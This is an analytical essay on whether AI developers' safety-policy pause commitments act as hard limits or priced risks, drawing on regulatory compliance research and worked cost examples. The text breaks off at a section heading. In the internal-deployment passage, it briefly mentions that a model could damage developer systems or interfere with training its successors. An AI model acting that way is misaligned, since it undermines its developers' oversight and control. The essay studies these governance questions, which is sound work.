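# Do AI developers treat their safety commitments as binding or as priced risks?

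## What AI developers have promised

A frontier AI safety policy is a document in which a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the steps it will take if it finds them. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, published the first. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nearly all contain some form of pause commitment, a promise to stop training a model or to withhold it until the company has protections that match the danger.

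Such a promise is easy to keep while models are weak. But suppose a developer has a new model ready to sell, and its tests suggest the model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The filter meant to block such requests still lets some through, and the engineers want two more months to fix it. Two rivals will release comparable models in three or four weeks. The company has publicly promised to wait, but nobody outside the company has seen the test results.

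The company's promise to wait can be understood as a hard limit or as a priced risk. If it is a hard limit, the company waits however much it loses by doing so, at least within the range of losses it can expect. If it is a priced risk, the company waits only while it would lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. A company would wait under either reading when it loses little by waiting, so a promise kept under those conditions does not show which reading is correct.

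### How a safety policy works

The promises are conditional, and a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, calls them "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and it will delay release or further development if they are not ready. Part of the appeal is that people who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can both sign up, since the sceptics expect the commitment to require little beyond testing. This also makes the promise easy to make, because a company could have signed without expecting that keeping it would ever lose the company money.

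A developer first sets a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which the developer must act. Biological weapons are the usual example. Anthropic's threshold is reached when a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

Next the developer has to find out whether a model has reached that level. Nobody can run the direct experiment of giving novices the model and seeing whether they could build a weapon, so some developers have volunteers attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. More often, developers ask the model biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably safe, but a pass is harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most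 of the quick tests, so it cannot argue strongly that the risk is low or that it is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

A model can also cross the line between one test and the next. Anthropic's first policy addressed this with a buffer. The company measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It aimed to set its tests to trigger at a sixth of the level it was worried about, and promised to test again after every fourfold increase. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one test would therefore be at most four-sixths, or two-thirds, of that level at the next. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, saying that the science of testing could not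 support so precise a buffer.

Developers have also promised safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model. Some safeguards limit what users can get from the model by training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring for misuse. In 2023, Anthropic planned to test these safeguards by having experts spend dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get help from the model, and to release the model only if the experts failed. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who has them can train the model to stop refusing.

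Anthropic was unusually specific about what it would do if a test triggered. If the next level of protection was ready, the company would switch it on and continue training. If not, it would stop training while staff studied the model. If they concluded that the test had been too cautious, they would write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the danger threshold, training would stay stopped until the company had defined the next level and built the security for it. If the model was already past the threshold, the company would lock down the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

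A company acting in good faith needs the "too cautious" branch because the tests are crude and some alarms will be false, but under commercial pressure it could also use the branch to avoid its commitments.

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the staff member in charge of the policy normally make the final decision. Neither company has to get the consent of a government or an independent auditor.

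### What a company can promise to do

The word "pausing" is often used to cover several different promises. A developer can promise to stop training a model, to keep it from the public, to limit how its own staff use it, or merely to tell people about it. These promises differ greatly in how much they burden the developer.

OpenAI's framework separates the first two most clearly, because it has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It reaches "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without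 human help. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards, and the framework's instruction was to "halt further development" until it had.

METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42), while Cohere, a Canadian developer, had neither. Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had conditions for halting release but not development. The wording of these conditions varies in strength. In 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if its safeguards were late it "would put on hold further deployment or development,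 or implement additional protocols", which allowed it to add protocols instead of pausing.

A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it inside the company to write code and run experiments. This internal deployment may be worth more than the first months of sales if it speeds up work on the next model. It also carries its own risks, since a model with access to the developer's systems could damage them or interfere with the training of its successors. Developers' promises about internal deployment are patchier than their promises about public release. OpenAI requires protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before it widely uses a model with High cybersecurity skills inside the company. For a model with High biological skills, it requires protections against misuse only before external release. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic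 promised to log all internal use of its more dangerous models for at least 30 days and to monitor the logs. By November 2026, OpenAI was treating internal use as a separate stage, and *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards between research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Promises to publish constrain developers the least, because a report does not delay a launch, though it can embarrass the company and gives outsiders something to check. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks significantly greater than any it has already analysed publicly.

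Stopping training is much harder for a developer than publishing a report, because it delays the model in question and probably the ones that would have built on it. When OpenAI tightened security around its research in the summer of 2026, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that publishes every report on time has shown very little about whether it would stop a training run. Only promises that are hard to keep could show whether a developer treats its commitments as hard limits or as priced risks.

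### From the White House to twelve policies

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the earliest joint promises, which the Biden administration announced in July 2023. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. They did not promise to pause, or to take any other specific action, if a test went badly. An Associated Press report carried by PBS on the day of the announcement noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

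Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, added the missing consequence. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models ran ahead of its ability to meet its own safety requirements. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the new policy, calls this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been developing the general idea and advised on the text. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it expected the nearest requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". That wording describes a hard limit, but the financial planning is a more interesting sign of commitment, since a company that never meant to pause would have no reason to plan for one.

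OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its framework, under which it scored each model's risk after safeguards. It could release only models that scored "medium" or lower and continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Also in May 2024, the idea spread to most of the industry when sixteen companies, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China, signed commitments at a summit in Seoul, published in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to assess the risks of its models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and set out what it would do if a model reached them. The strongest sentence is in the fourth paragraph, where the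 signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk below the threshold.

On its own, that sentence contains no exception for cost or competition. But each company sets its own threshold, with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government. The signatories also noted at the outset that their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes in public. The Seoul commitments therefore combine an absolute prohibition with a threshold that the company can move. Whether a signatory has bound itself depends a great deal on what it does with the threshold as a model approaches it.

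The signatories agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined after Seoul. By METR's count in December 2025, ten of the original sixteen had published a policy; IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not. The chip maker NVIDIA and the coding start-up Magic had also published policies, bringing the total to twelve. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its general pause commitment with narrower promises, some of which depend on what its competitors do.

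### Who needs to know

Companies made all of these commitments voluntarily, and they can rewrite their own policies. But lawmakers have begun to make such policies mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

If the promises are hard limits, regulators may only need to make companies publish them and report honestly. If they are priced risks, someone has to work out what penalty, probably a very large one, would outweigh a few months' lead over a rival. On the day of the Seoul announcement, the trade magazine Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", which is a reasonable answer only if the promises are hard limits.

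A promise to delay a launch until safeguards are ready influences a company's staff through their belief that the company will keep it. Anthropic has described its original policy as an "internal forcing function", a way of making employees treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model rather than as something to finish afterwards. Engineers who expect a launch to be delayed if a safety filter isn't ready have a reason to finish it, and their managers have a reason to assign enough people to the work. The deadline no longer gives them that reason if everyone expects the company to launch anyway. These expectations also affect whether employees think a shortfall is worth reporting.

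Customers have reasons both to worry about a pause and to want safety commitments kept. A business that plans a product around next spring's model has to allow for the chance that the model will not arrive. Anthropic recognised this in 2023 and promised that its partners would keep the models they already had during any pause. But a hospital or bank that chose a supplier partly for its safety policy would want to know if the policy held only when it was easy to follow.

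Competitors may read a developer's safety commitments more closely than anyone else. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", with each developer copying and improving on the others' protections. This works only if developers believe their competitors would actually stop when their commitments require it, because then they can wait too without falling behind. A developer that suspects its competitors would continue if stopping put them at too great a disadvantage has good reason to continue as well, which puts any developer that waits further behind.

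## Calculating, principled and incompetent firms: the debate over why companies obey rules

Government inspectors have long had to work out why companies break rules, because the reason affects whether they should threaten a company, argue with it or help it. Economists took up the question in the 1960s, and political scientists and sociologists later interviewed inspectors and managers about it. Nearly all of this work concerns rules that governments write and enforce, whereas AI developers wrote their own safety policies. But it offers several explanations of why a company might keep or break a burdensome commitment, and some evidence for each.

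### Weighing the penalty against the cost

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence, on this account, if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. For a company facing a rule, let C be the cost of complying, p the probability that a regulator catches a violation, and F the penalty. The company complies if

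C < p × F

Suppose a factory would have to spend $10 million on a filter. If the regulator catches one violator in twenty and fines it $100 million, the expected penalty is $5 million, so the factory doesn't buy the filter. The regulator could change the factory's decision by raising the fine above $200 million or by catching more than one violator in ten.

This comparison leaves out attitudes to risk, which Becker's fuller version includes. If Y is the offender's income from the offence and f is the punishment expressed in money, the expected utility of the offence is

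EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much the offender values a given income. Halving p and doubling f leaves the expected penalty unchanged but makes the offence more of a gamble, which puts off people who dislike risk and attracts people who like it. Rare, heavy fines are also cheap for the state, as Becker pointed out, because police and courts cost money and a fine costs very little to collect.

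Becker thought that criminals had the same basic motives as everyone else but faced different costs and benefits. He put other influences, such as "law-abidingness", into a catch-all variable. But a scruple treated this way is just one more reason not to break the law, and a large enough gain can outweigh it.

### Three kinds of firm

The political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz thought that economic calculation explained only some violations. They interviewed American regulators and managers at steel foundries, oil refineries, nursing homes and other businesses, but did not claim that their sample was representative. In 1984 they drew on these interviews to set out three explanations of why companies break rules, each calling for a different response.

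A calculating firm, which Kagan and Scholz called an "amoral calculator", obeys a rule only when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it. The regulator's best response is to deter violations with frequent inspections and penalties large enough to make them unprofitable.

A principled firm, their "political citizen", is usually inclined to comply but will break rules it thinks unreasonable. For example, a foundry manager might refuse to redesign noisy machinery because ear plugs would protect the workers about as well for much less money. A bigger fine might force the manager to give in, but it wouldn't address the objection. The regulator should instead use persuasion, explaining the rule and being willing to adjust it if the manager turns out to be right.

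An incompetent firm breaks rules because it is badly organised. Head office may have an excellent safety policy that nobody has explained to the night shift. An inspector can help such a firm more by advising it than by fining it, since a fine leaves its staff just as confused.

An inspector who misjudges a company can make things worse. A calculating firm will exploit a trusting inspector, while a principled firm may stop cooperating and start looking for loopholes if an inspector treats it as a crook. A nursing home administrator complained to a researcher that inspectors from one agency "always assume the worst".

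The three types of firm are also hard to tell apart from outside. Kagan and Scholz recognised that a calculating firm that worries about its long-term reputation may behave just like a good citizen. They also noted that executives who break a rule to save money may convince themselves afterwards that the rule was unreasonable. So if a company objects to a rule only once the rule has become expensive, the objection is fairly weak evidence that the company is acting on principle.

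### A game between firm and regulator

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, used a simple game to show that even a company that cares only about money may do better by cooperating with regulators. He had come across a California manufacturer that was legally required to install a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases, but persuaded its local air pollution agency to let it switch to a thicker oil instead. The oil cut emissions by more than the scrubber would have and saved the company millions of dollars.

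Both sides took a risk in making such a deal. The company could have exaggerated how well the new method worked, and the agency could have let the company pay for the new method and then demanded the scrubber as well. The company sent formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

Scholz gave illustrative figures for the possible outcomes, with the company's yearly costs in dollars and the yearly reduction in pollution in tons.

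| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces the letter of the law |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

Regardless of what the other does, the company saves $1 million by evading and the regulator gets a further reduction of 25 tons by being strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if they play only once, they end up in the bottom right-hand corner, with a cost of $3 million and a reduction of 75 tons, even though both would prefer the top left.

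But a regulator and a company usually meet repeatedly. Scholz suggested that the regulator should play "tit for tat", starting out flexible, getting strict after the company evades, and becoming flexible again once it complies. Whether this works depends on how much the company cares about the future. Scholz represented this with a number, w, which combines the ordinary discounting of future money with the probability of another round. If w is 0.8, a cost of $1 million next year counts as $800,000 today.

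At that value, a company that always complies has a total discounted cost of $2 million ÷ (1 − 0.8), or $10 million. A company that always evades pays $1 million in the first year but $3 million in every later year, for a discounted total of $13 million. Alternating between the two costs about $11.7 million, so always complying is the cheapest of the three strategies.

More generally, let r be the company's payoff when both sides cooperate, t its payoff when it evades a flexible regulator, s its payoff when it complies with a strict one, and q its payoff when it evades a strict one. The company does best to comply in every round, even if it evaded in the previous one, when w is greater than both (t − r)/(r − s) and (q − s)/(t − q). With Scholz's figures, both fractions equal 0.5, well below the w of about 0.8 that he estimated for a typical industrial corporation at the time. For a company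 that is desperate for cash, w may be much lower, and for one that believes it is playing the final round, w is zero.

Scholz also thought this could explain an impression Chester Bowles formed while running American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would always try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would comply as long as the government convincingly threatened the 5 percent. The figures are one official's rough guess, but writers on regulation have repeated them ever since. If they are roughly right, most companies' compliance depends on what they see happening to others.

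### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite turned tit for tat into a more practical scheme. A regulator starts with persuasion. If the company still doesn't comply, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. They drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom and very few should reach the top.

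The steps in the middle matter because an extreme penalty is difficult to use. A broadcasting regulator whose only penalty is to take a television station off the air cannot credibly threaten to do so over a minor offence. A series of smaller penalties gives the regulator threats it could carry out. Escalation also makes it less attractive for a company to prolong negotiations in the hope of a more lenient deal.

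Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a regulator with severe penalties in reserve would seldom need them. Braithwaite had helped classify 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced their rules. One group, the "benign big guns", had enormous powers they hardly ever used. The Reserve Bank, for instance, could take over private banks. But the data did not show how well each agency achieved its goals, so some of these agencies may simply have been timid.

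The legal scholar Rechtschaffen (2000) wanted to keep deterrence at the centre of environmental enforcement and add more help with compliance, more flexibility and mandatory disclosure. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that persuasion would fail against some companies without a credible threat behind it, so their disagreement with Rechtschaffen is narrower than it first appears.

### What deters companies in practice

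There is good evidence that enforcement changes what companies do. A literature review published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found strong evidence that inspections and penalties deter both the companies that regulators punish and others that might have broken the same rules. Enforcement may reduce emissions even in industries where compliance is already high.

It is less clear that companies respond by doing Becker's calculation, which would require managers to hear about penalties and revise their estimates of p and F. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) tested whether managers do this in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*. They picked eight cases that the EPA had announced in the second half of 2000, including one in which a chemical company paid a $4.5 million penalty after repeatedly failing to find and repair leaks. They then surveyed environmental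 managers by telephone at 233 facilities in the same industries, 80 percent of those they approached.

Only 42 percent of the managers recognised the case from their own industry when the interviewer described it. But 89 percent could name an enforcement action against another company, and 63 percent said they had done something about compliance after hearing of such a case. Most of the firms were already complying for other reasons. Thornton and colleagues concluded that news of a penalty mainly reminded managers to check that their procedures were working, and reassured them that they weren't foolish to spend money on compliance while competitors cut corners.

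The 63 percent figure relies on managers' reports, and few environmental managers would want to admit to a researcher that they had heard about a violation and done nothing. About 70 percent of the facilities also had fewer than 100 employees, which matters because large and small companies seem to respond differently. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) interviewed managers in the chemical and electroplating industries for *Motivating Management* and found that deterrence concerned small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones. The general knowledge that inspectors were active mattered far more than any particular penalty.

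A survey by Oregon's environmental agency, Oregon DEQ, supports a similar conclusion. Over three years, 38 percent of the companies surveyed made changes after hearing about inspections, 33 percent after hearing about the agency's technical assistance, and only 14 percent after hearing about penalties against other firms. A calculating firm would have little use for technical assistance unless it already had a reason to comply, so the 33 percent figure suggests that incompetence explains many violations.

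### Pulp mills and the "social licence"

Some companies go well beyond what the law requires, which is hard to explain by fear of fines. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the American states of Washington and Georgia. They interviewed managers, and in most cases regulators and corporate officials too, and collected water pollution data for 1998 and 1999. At the nine American and Canadian mills where they could make the comparison, discharges of organic pollution averaged 38 percent of the legal limit.

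The mills' performance did not depend much on which government regulated them, although American regulators had a reputation for being much more legalistic and punitive than the others. Management made a bigger difference. The researchers used what managers said and did to place each mill on a scale from "Environmental Laggard" to "True Believer", which they had developed before analysing the pollution data. Scores on this scale correlated with performance on organic pollution (0.76), suspended solids (0.66) and chlorinated compounds (0.57).

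Managers often said that they had to satisfy a "social licence" as well as a legal one, meaning the expectations of neighbours, environmental groups and the wider public, who can cause trouble for a company even if it has broken no law. At one mill, managers said they feared informal sanctions from the public and the media more than legal ones.

Two mills in Washington state show how this might work. Both answered to the same regulators under the same laws. One stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in full view of office workers and commuters, and its environmental manager met local activists two or three times a month. The other was the main employer in a small, isolated town. The researchers estimated that the isolated mill discharged nearly four times as much organic pollution, even though its parent corporation was larger and had more money. But visibility wasn't enough by itself,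 since the city mill became open to activists only after a change of management.

Companies would also spend only up to a limit. One mill in British Columbia invested $1 billion in new facilities and began making paper without any chlorine, going well beyond what the law required. The paper was cream-coloured and cost more to make, and too few customers wanted it. As its losses mounted, the mill went back to using some chlorine, though it remained one of the cleanest in the study. Its managers' commitment seems to have been real, but only up to a certain cost.

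Fourteen mills are too few to separate the effects of management, money and public pressure, which Kagan and colleagues found were connected. Mills whose parent companies had been more profitable in the early 1990s tended to have cleaner technology and lower emissions by the end of the decade. Regulation had also caused much of the earlier reduction in pollution. American mills, for example, had to install more advanced wastewater treatment in the 1970s. The differences that remained in 1999 were among companies that all generally obeyed the law.

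### Promises without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer parallel to AI safety policies, because companies set the standards themselves. The industry's American trade association started it in 1989, when the public had a low opinion of chemical companies. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people.

A programme like this has weaknesses that Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, classed as free riding, adverse selection and moral hazard. The public tends to blame the whole industry for one company's accident, so every company benefits when the others behave well. A company can therefore enjoy the industry's improved reputation without doing much to earn it (free riding). The dirtiest companies may be especially keen to join because they have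 the most to gain from looking respectable (adverse selection), and membership may then let them relax their efforts (moral hazard).

Supporters of self-regulation expected membership to gradually change how companies behaved, as managers came to see the programme's standards as normal. Critics expected companies to take advantage of any programme that did not punish them. King and Lenox tested both views on Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and found more support for the critics' view. They concluded that opportunism could overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

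The industry later strengthened the programme. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party checks (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Lenox thought the chemical industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency.

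King later said in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and that they need clear, impartial checks on compliance. Like the early version of Responsible Care, the AI companies' Seoul commitments set out what the signatories agreed to do but set no penalty for failing to do it.

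### Several motives in one company

Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, which Ayres and Braithwaite drew on heavily, suggests that it is a considerable simplification to treat a company as a single decision-maker with a single motive, as this section has done so far. Safety directors in coal mines and directors of nursing sometimes helped inspectors enforce rules that their own companies were resisting. They would take an inspector aside, point out a problem that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on a repair.

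Individual managers had mixed motives too. Braithwaite spent three days watching one nursing home administrator who cared deeply about her residents, enjoyed having power over them, and kept a close eye on the money. Which motive showed most depended on the situation. Inspectors knew this and tried to bring out the caring side by talking about the residents' welfare. One inspector admitted that an owner who cared only about profit could hardly say so. Managers' statements to a regulator are therefore poor evidence of what they will do afterwards.

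The owners of some homes set a minimum standard of care and pursued profit only after meeting it. The standard could be depressingly low, yet two owners of otherwise poor homes took a substantial loss to keep residents who had run out of money and had no right to government benefits. Ayres and Braithwaite also considered managers who act responsibly until the money at stake passes a certain amount, and then act as if they cared only about money. Until that point, nobody could distinguish them from managers who would always act responsibly.

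Ayres and Braithwaite thought that self-interest no longer explains anything if it is stretched to include altruism, as an economist could do by arguing that honest people act honestly because they enjoy feeling honest. It is more useful for a regulator to ask what will influence a particular manager now. A manager who takes pride in obeying the law may resent an inspector who assumes that only a fine will work.

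### When the company writes the rule

Becker's comparison still makes sense for a voluntary promise if F includes losses other than fines. An AI developer that breaks its safety policy might lose staff who joined because of the policy, customers who relied on it or investors who fear a scandal, and journalists can make these losses larger. The evidence from pulp mills suggests that informal penalties can be powerful. But people can see and smell a pulp mill, and the law required the mills to report their discharges. Usually only the developer knows the results of tests on an unreleased model, so it has considerable control over p, the probability that anyone discovers a breach.

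Unlike a factory, a developer can also change a rule before breaking it. Whether it is penalized then depends on whether outsiders see the change as a broken promise. This also makes principled disagreement harder to judge. A foundry manager who objects to a noise rule is disagreeing with officials, while a developer that objects to its own safety policy has to explain why it changed its mind. It may have a good reason, such as better evidence about which tests work. Incompetence is also a plausible reason for failure when the safeguards are new and the company is growing quickly, although a developer that sets its own deadlines has less excuse for not knowing what they require.

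Scholz's game applies less well to AI developers because they don't face a single regulator. Employees, customers and journalists each respond separately, and they have no agreed way to forgive a company that corrects its mistakes. A developer that openly reports a missed safeguard could easily get worse publicity than one that keeps quiet, much like the company in Scholz's game that cooperates and is treated strictly anyway. Developers may also give less weight to the future. An executive who believes that the next few months will decide which company leads the industry has a low w, and under Scholz's figures a company with w below 0.5 can do better by evading.

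Voluntary promises also lack most of the steps in the enforcement pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation, a middle way between self-regulation and detailed government rules. Each company would write its own rules, and the government would approve them and enforce them if the company failed to. AI developers have written the rules, but apart from a few recent laws such as California's, governments have neither approved nor enforced them.

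This leaves much of the enforcement to people inside the company. Corporate safety managers told Kagan and Scholz that supervisors cooperated more readily when the managers could say, "That's the law." Under a voluntary policy, a safety manager at an AI developer can say only that a rule is company policy, often to the executives who can change it.

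## The difference between a hard limit and a price

Suppose a safety manager tells an executive that company policy forbids next week's launch. An executive who treats the policy as a priced risk will ask what the company would lose by breaking it, while one who treats it as a hard limit will ask how soon the safeguards it requires can be ready.

To state the difference exactly, let C be what a company loses by keeping a promise and L what it expects to lose by breaking it. L is Becker's expected penalty, with other losses counted as well as fines. A company that treats its promise as a priced risk keeps it when

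C < L

Let M be the highest cost of keeping the promise that the company could reasonably have expected when it made it. A company that treats its promise as a hard limit keeps it when

C ≤ M

The definition includes M because no company can promise to wait whatever happens. If waiting would bankrupt the company in a way nobody foresaw, the definition can't be used to predict whether it will wait. As long as L is below M, the company waits, whether L is large or small.

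### Two firms and a six-week delay

In a hypothetical example, two developers have each promised to withhold a new model until its safeguards are ready, but the safeguards will be six weeks late. Each developer thinks that if it released the model now, there would be a 50% chance of the public finding out, and that being found out would cost it $400 million in lost contracts, lost staff and legal trouble. The expected loss, L, is therefore $200 million. One developer treats the promise as a priced risk, while the other treats it as a hard limit, with M at $1 billion.

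| Cost of waiting per week | Cost of waiting six weeks | Priced-risk firm | Hard-limit firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $120 million | Waits | Waits |
| $60 million | $360 million | Releases | Waits |

The priced-risk firm breaks its commitment once keeping it costs about $33 million a week. Below that, it behaves the same as the firm with a hard limit, and both can truthfully say they gave up a lot of money to keep their word.

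A fall in L can also make the two firms act differently. If the developers become better at keeping secrets and the chance of discovery drops to one in five, L falls to $80 million. The priced-risk firm now releases its model even when waiting costs only $20 million a week, while the hard-limit firm still waits.

The priced-risk firm may also wait longer than it meant to. At $60 million a week, it will accept a three-week delay, which costs $180 million. If the engineers then ask for three more weeks, the first $180 million is already lost, and another $180 million is still less than $200 million, so the firm waits again. In total it loses $360 million to keep a promise it would have broken if the engineers had asked for six weeks at the start.

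### The view that a duty is a price

Some lawyers have thought that a legal duty is never more than a price. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to understand the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Such a man sees no difference between a fine for doing something and a tax of the same amount. Holmes thought the duty to keep a contract was likewise only "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it".

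Holmes took the bad man's view only to stop lawyers from confusing legal questions with moral ones. He denied that this was cynicism, and called the law a deposit of our moral life. He also made an exception for the few cases where a court will order someone to do a particular thing and imprison them if they refuse, and accepted that it made some sense to speak of a duty there.

The theory of efficient breach goes further and recommends breaking some contracts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021), a seller agrees to sell a widget for $10 to a buyer who values it at $15. Someone else then offers $16. The seller can take the $16, pay the first buyer $5 in damages, and keep $11 instead of $10. The first buyer is no worse off, and the widget goes to the person who values it most.

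Critics object that morality doesn't let people buy their way out of promises like this. One reply is that a commercial contract is a promise either to deliver the widget or to pay what delivery was worth to the buyer, so a seller who pays has kept the promise. That is plausible for two experienced companies with lawyers. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, less sophisticated parties may think they were promised the widget.

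An AI developer could make the same calculation, but it would lack the same justification. The disappointed buyer gets $5, but if a developer releases a dangerous model early and loses $200 million in contracts, none of that money goes to the people the model puts at risk.

The legal scholar Robert Cooter thought that lawyers tended to overlook prices and economists tended to overlook prohibitions. His article "Prices and Sanctions" (1984) defines a price as money paid for doing what is permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden. A factory charged $100 per ton of pollution pays the same amount for every ton, while a factory with a legal limit of 500 tons pays nothing for the first 500 and may pay a large penalty for the 501st.

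Because of this jump, Cooter expected people facing a sanction to respond more to where the line is than to moderate changes in the size of the penalty. This matters for safety policies because developers set their own thresholds. A developer just over its capability threshold can avoid the jump by raising the threshold.

Cooter also proposed a rule for choosing between the two. Officials should set a price if they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best. They should impose a sanction if they know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm. Nobody can measure the expected harm from releasing a particular AI model well enough to charge for it, which favours a sanction. But the tests for dangerous abilities are crude, so nobody is very sure where to set the limit either.

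### The day-care experiment

A small penalty may lead people to treat an obligation as a price. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but some parents came late, so a teacher had to stay with their children. The contract did not specify any consequence for lateness.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The other four centres had no fine, for comparison. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

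Late arrivals at the six centres averaged 8 per centre per week before the fine and about 16 while it was in force. After the centres dropped the fine, the average was about 19, not significantly different from the rate in the fine's last weeks. At the comparison centres, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. One is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, parents who were late too often might have worried that the centre would do something drastic, such as refusing to take their child. The fine suggested that the worst it would do was charge them 10 shekels, and parents still knew this after the centre removed the fine.

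The other explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents had seen the teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour, which they shouldn't abuse. Once the teacher's extra time had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. A related experiment gives this some support. People answered 50 questions from an IQ test, and those paid a tiny sum for each correct answer did worse than those offered no such payment.

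The study doesn't show that penalties usually backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and the parents' offence was trivial compared with releasing a dangerous model. But either explanation would be a problem for a safety policy with a weak penalty. If a developer breaks a promise and gets two days of bad press, its competitors learn roughly what would happen if they broke their own promises. If the informational explanation is right, announcing tougher rules later may not change their expectations until somebody enforces those rules.

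### Reasons that a promise excludes

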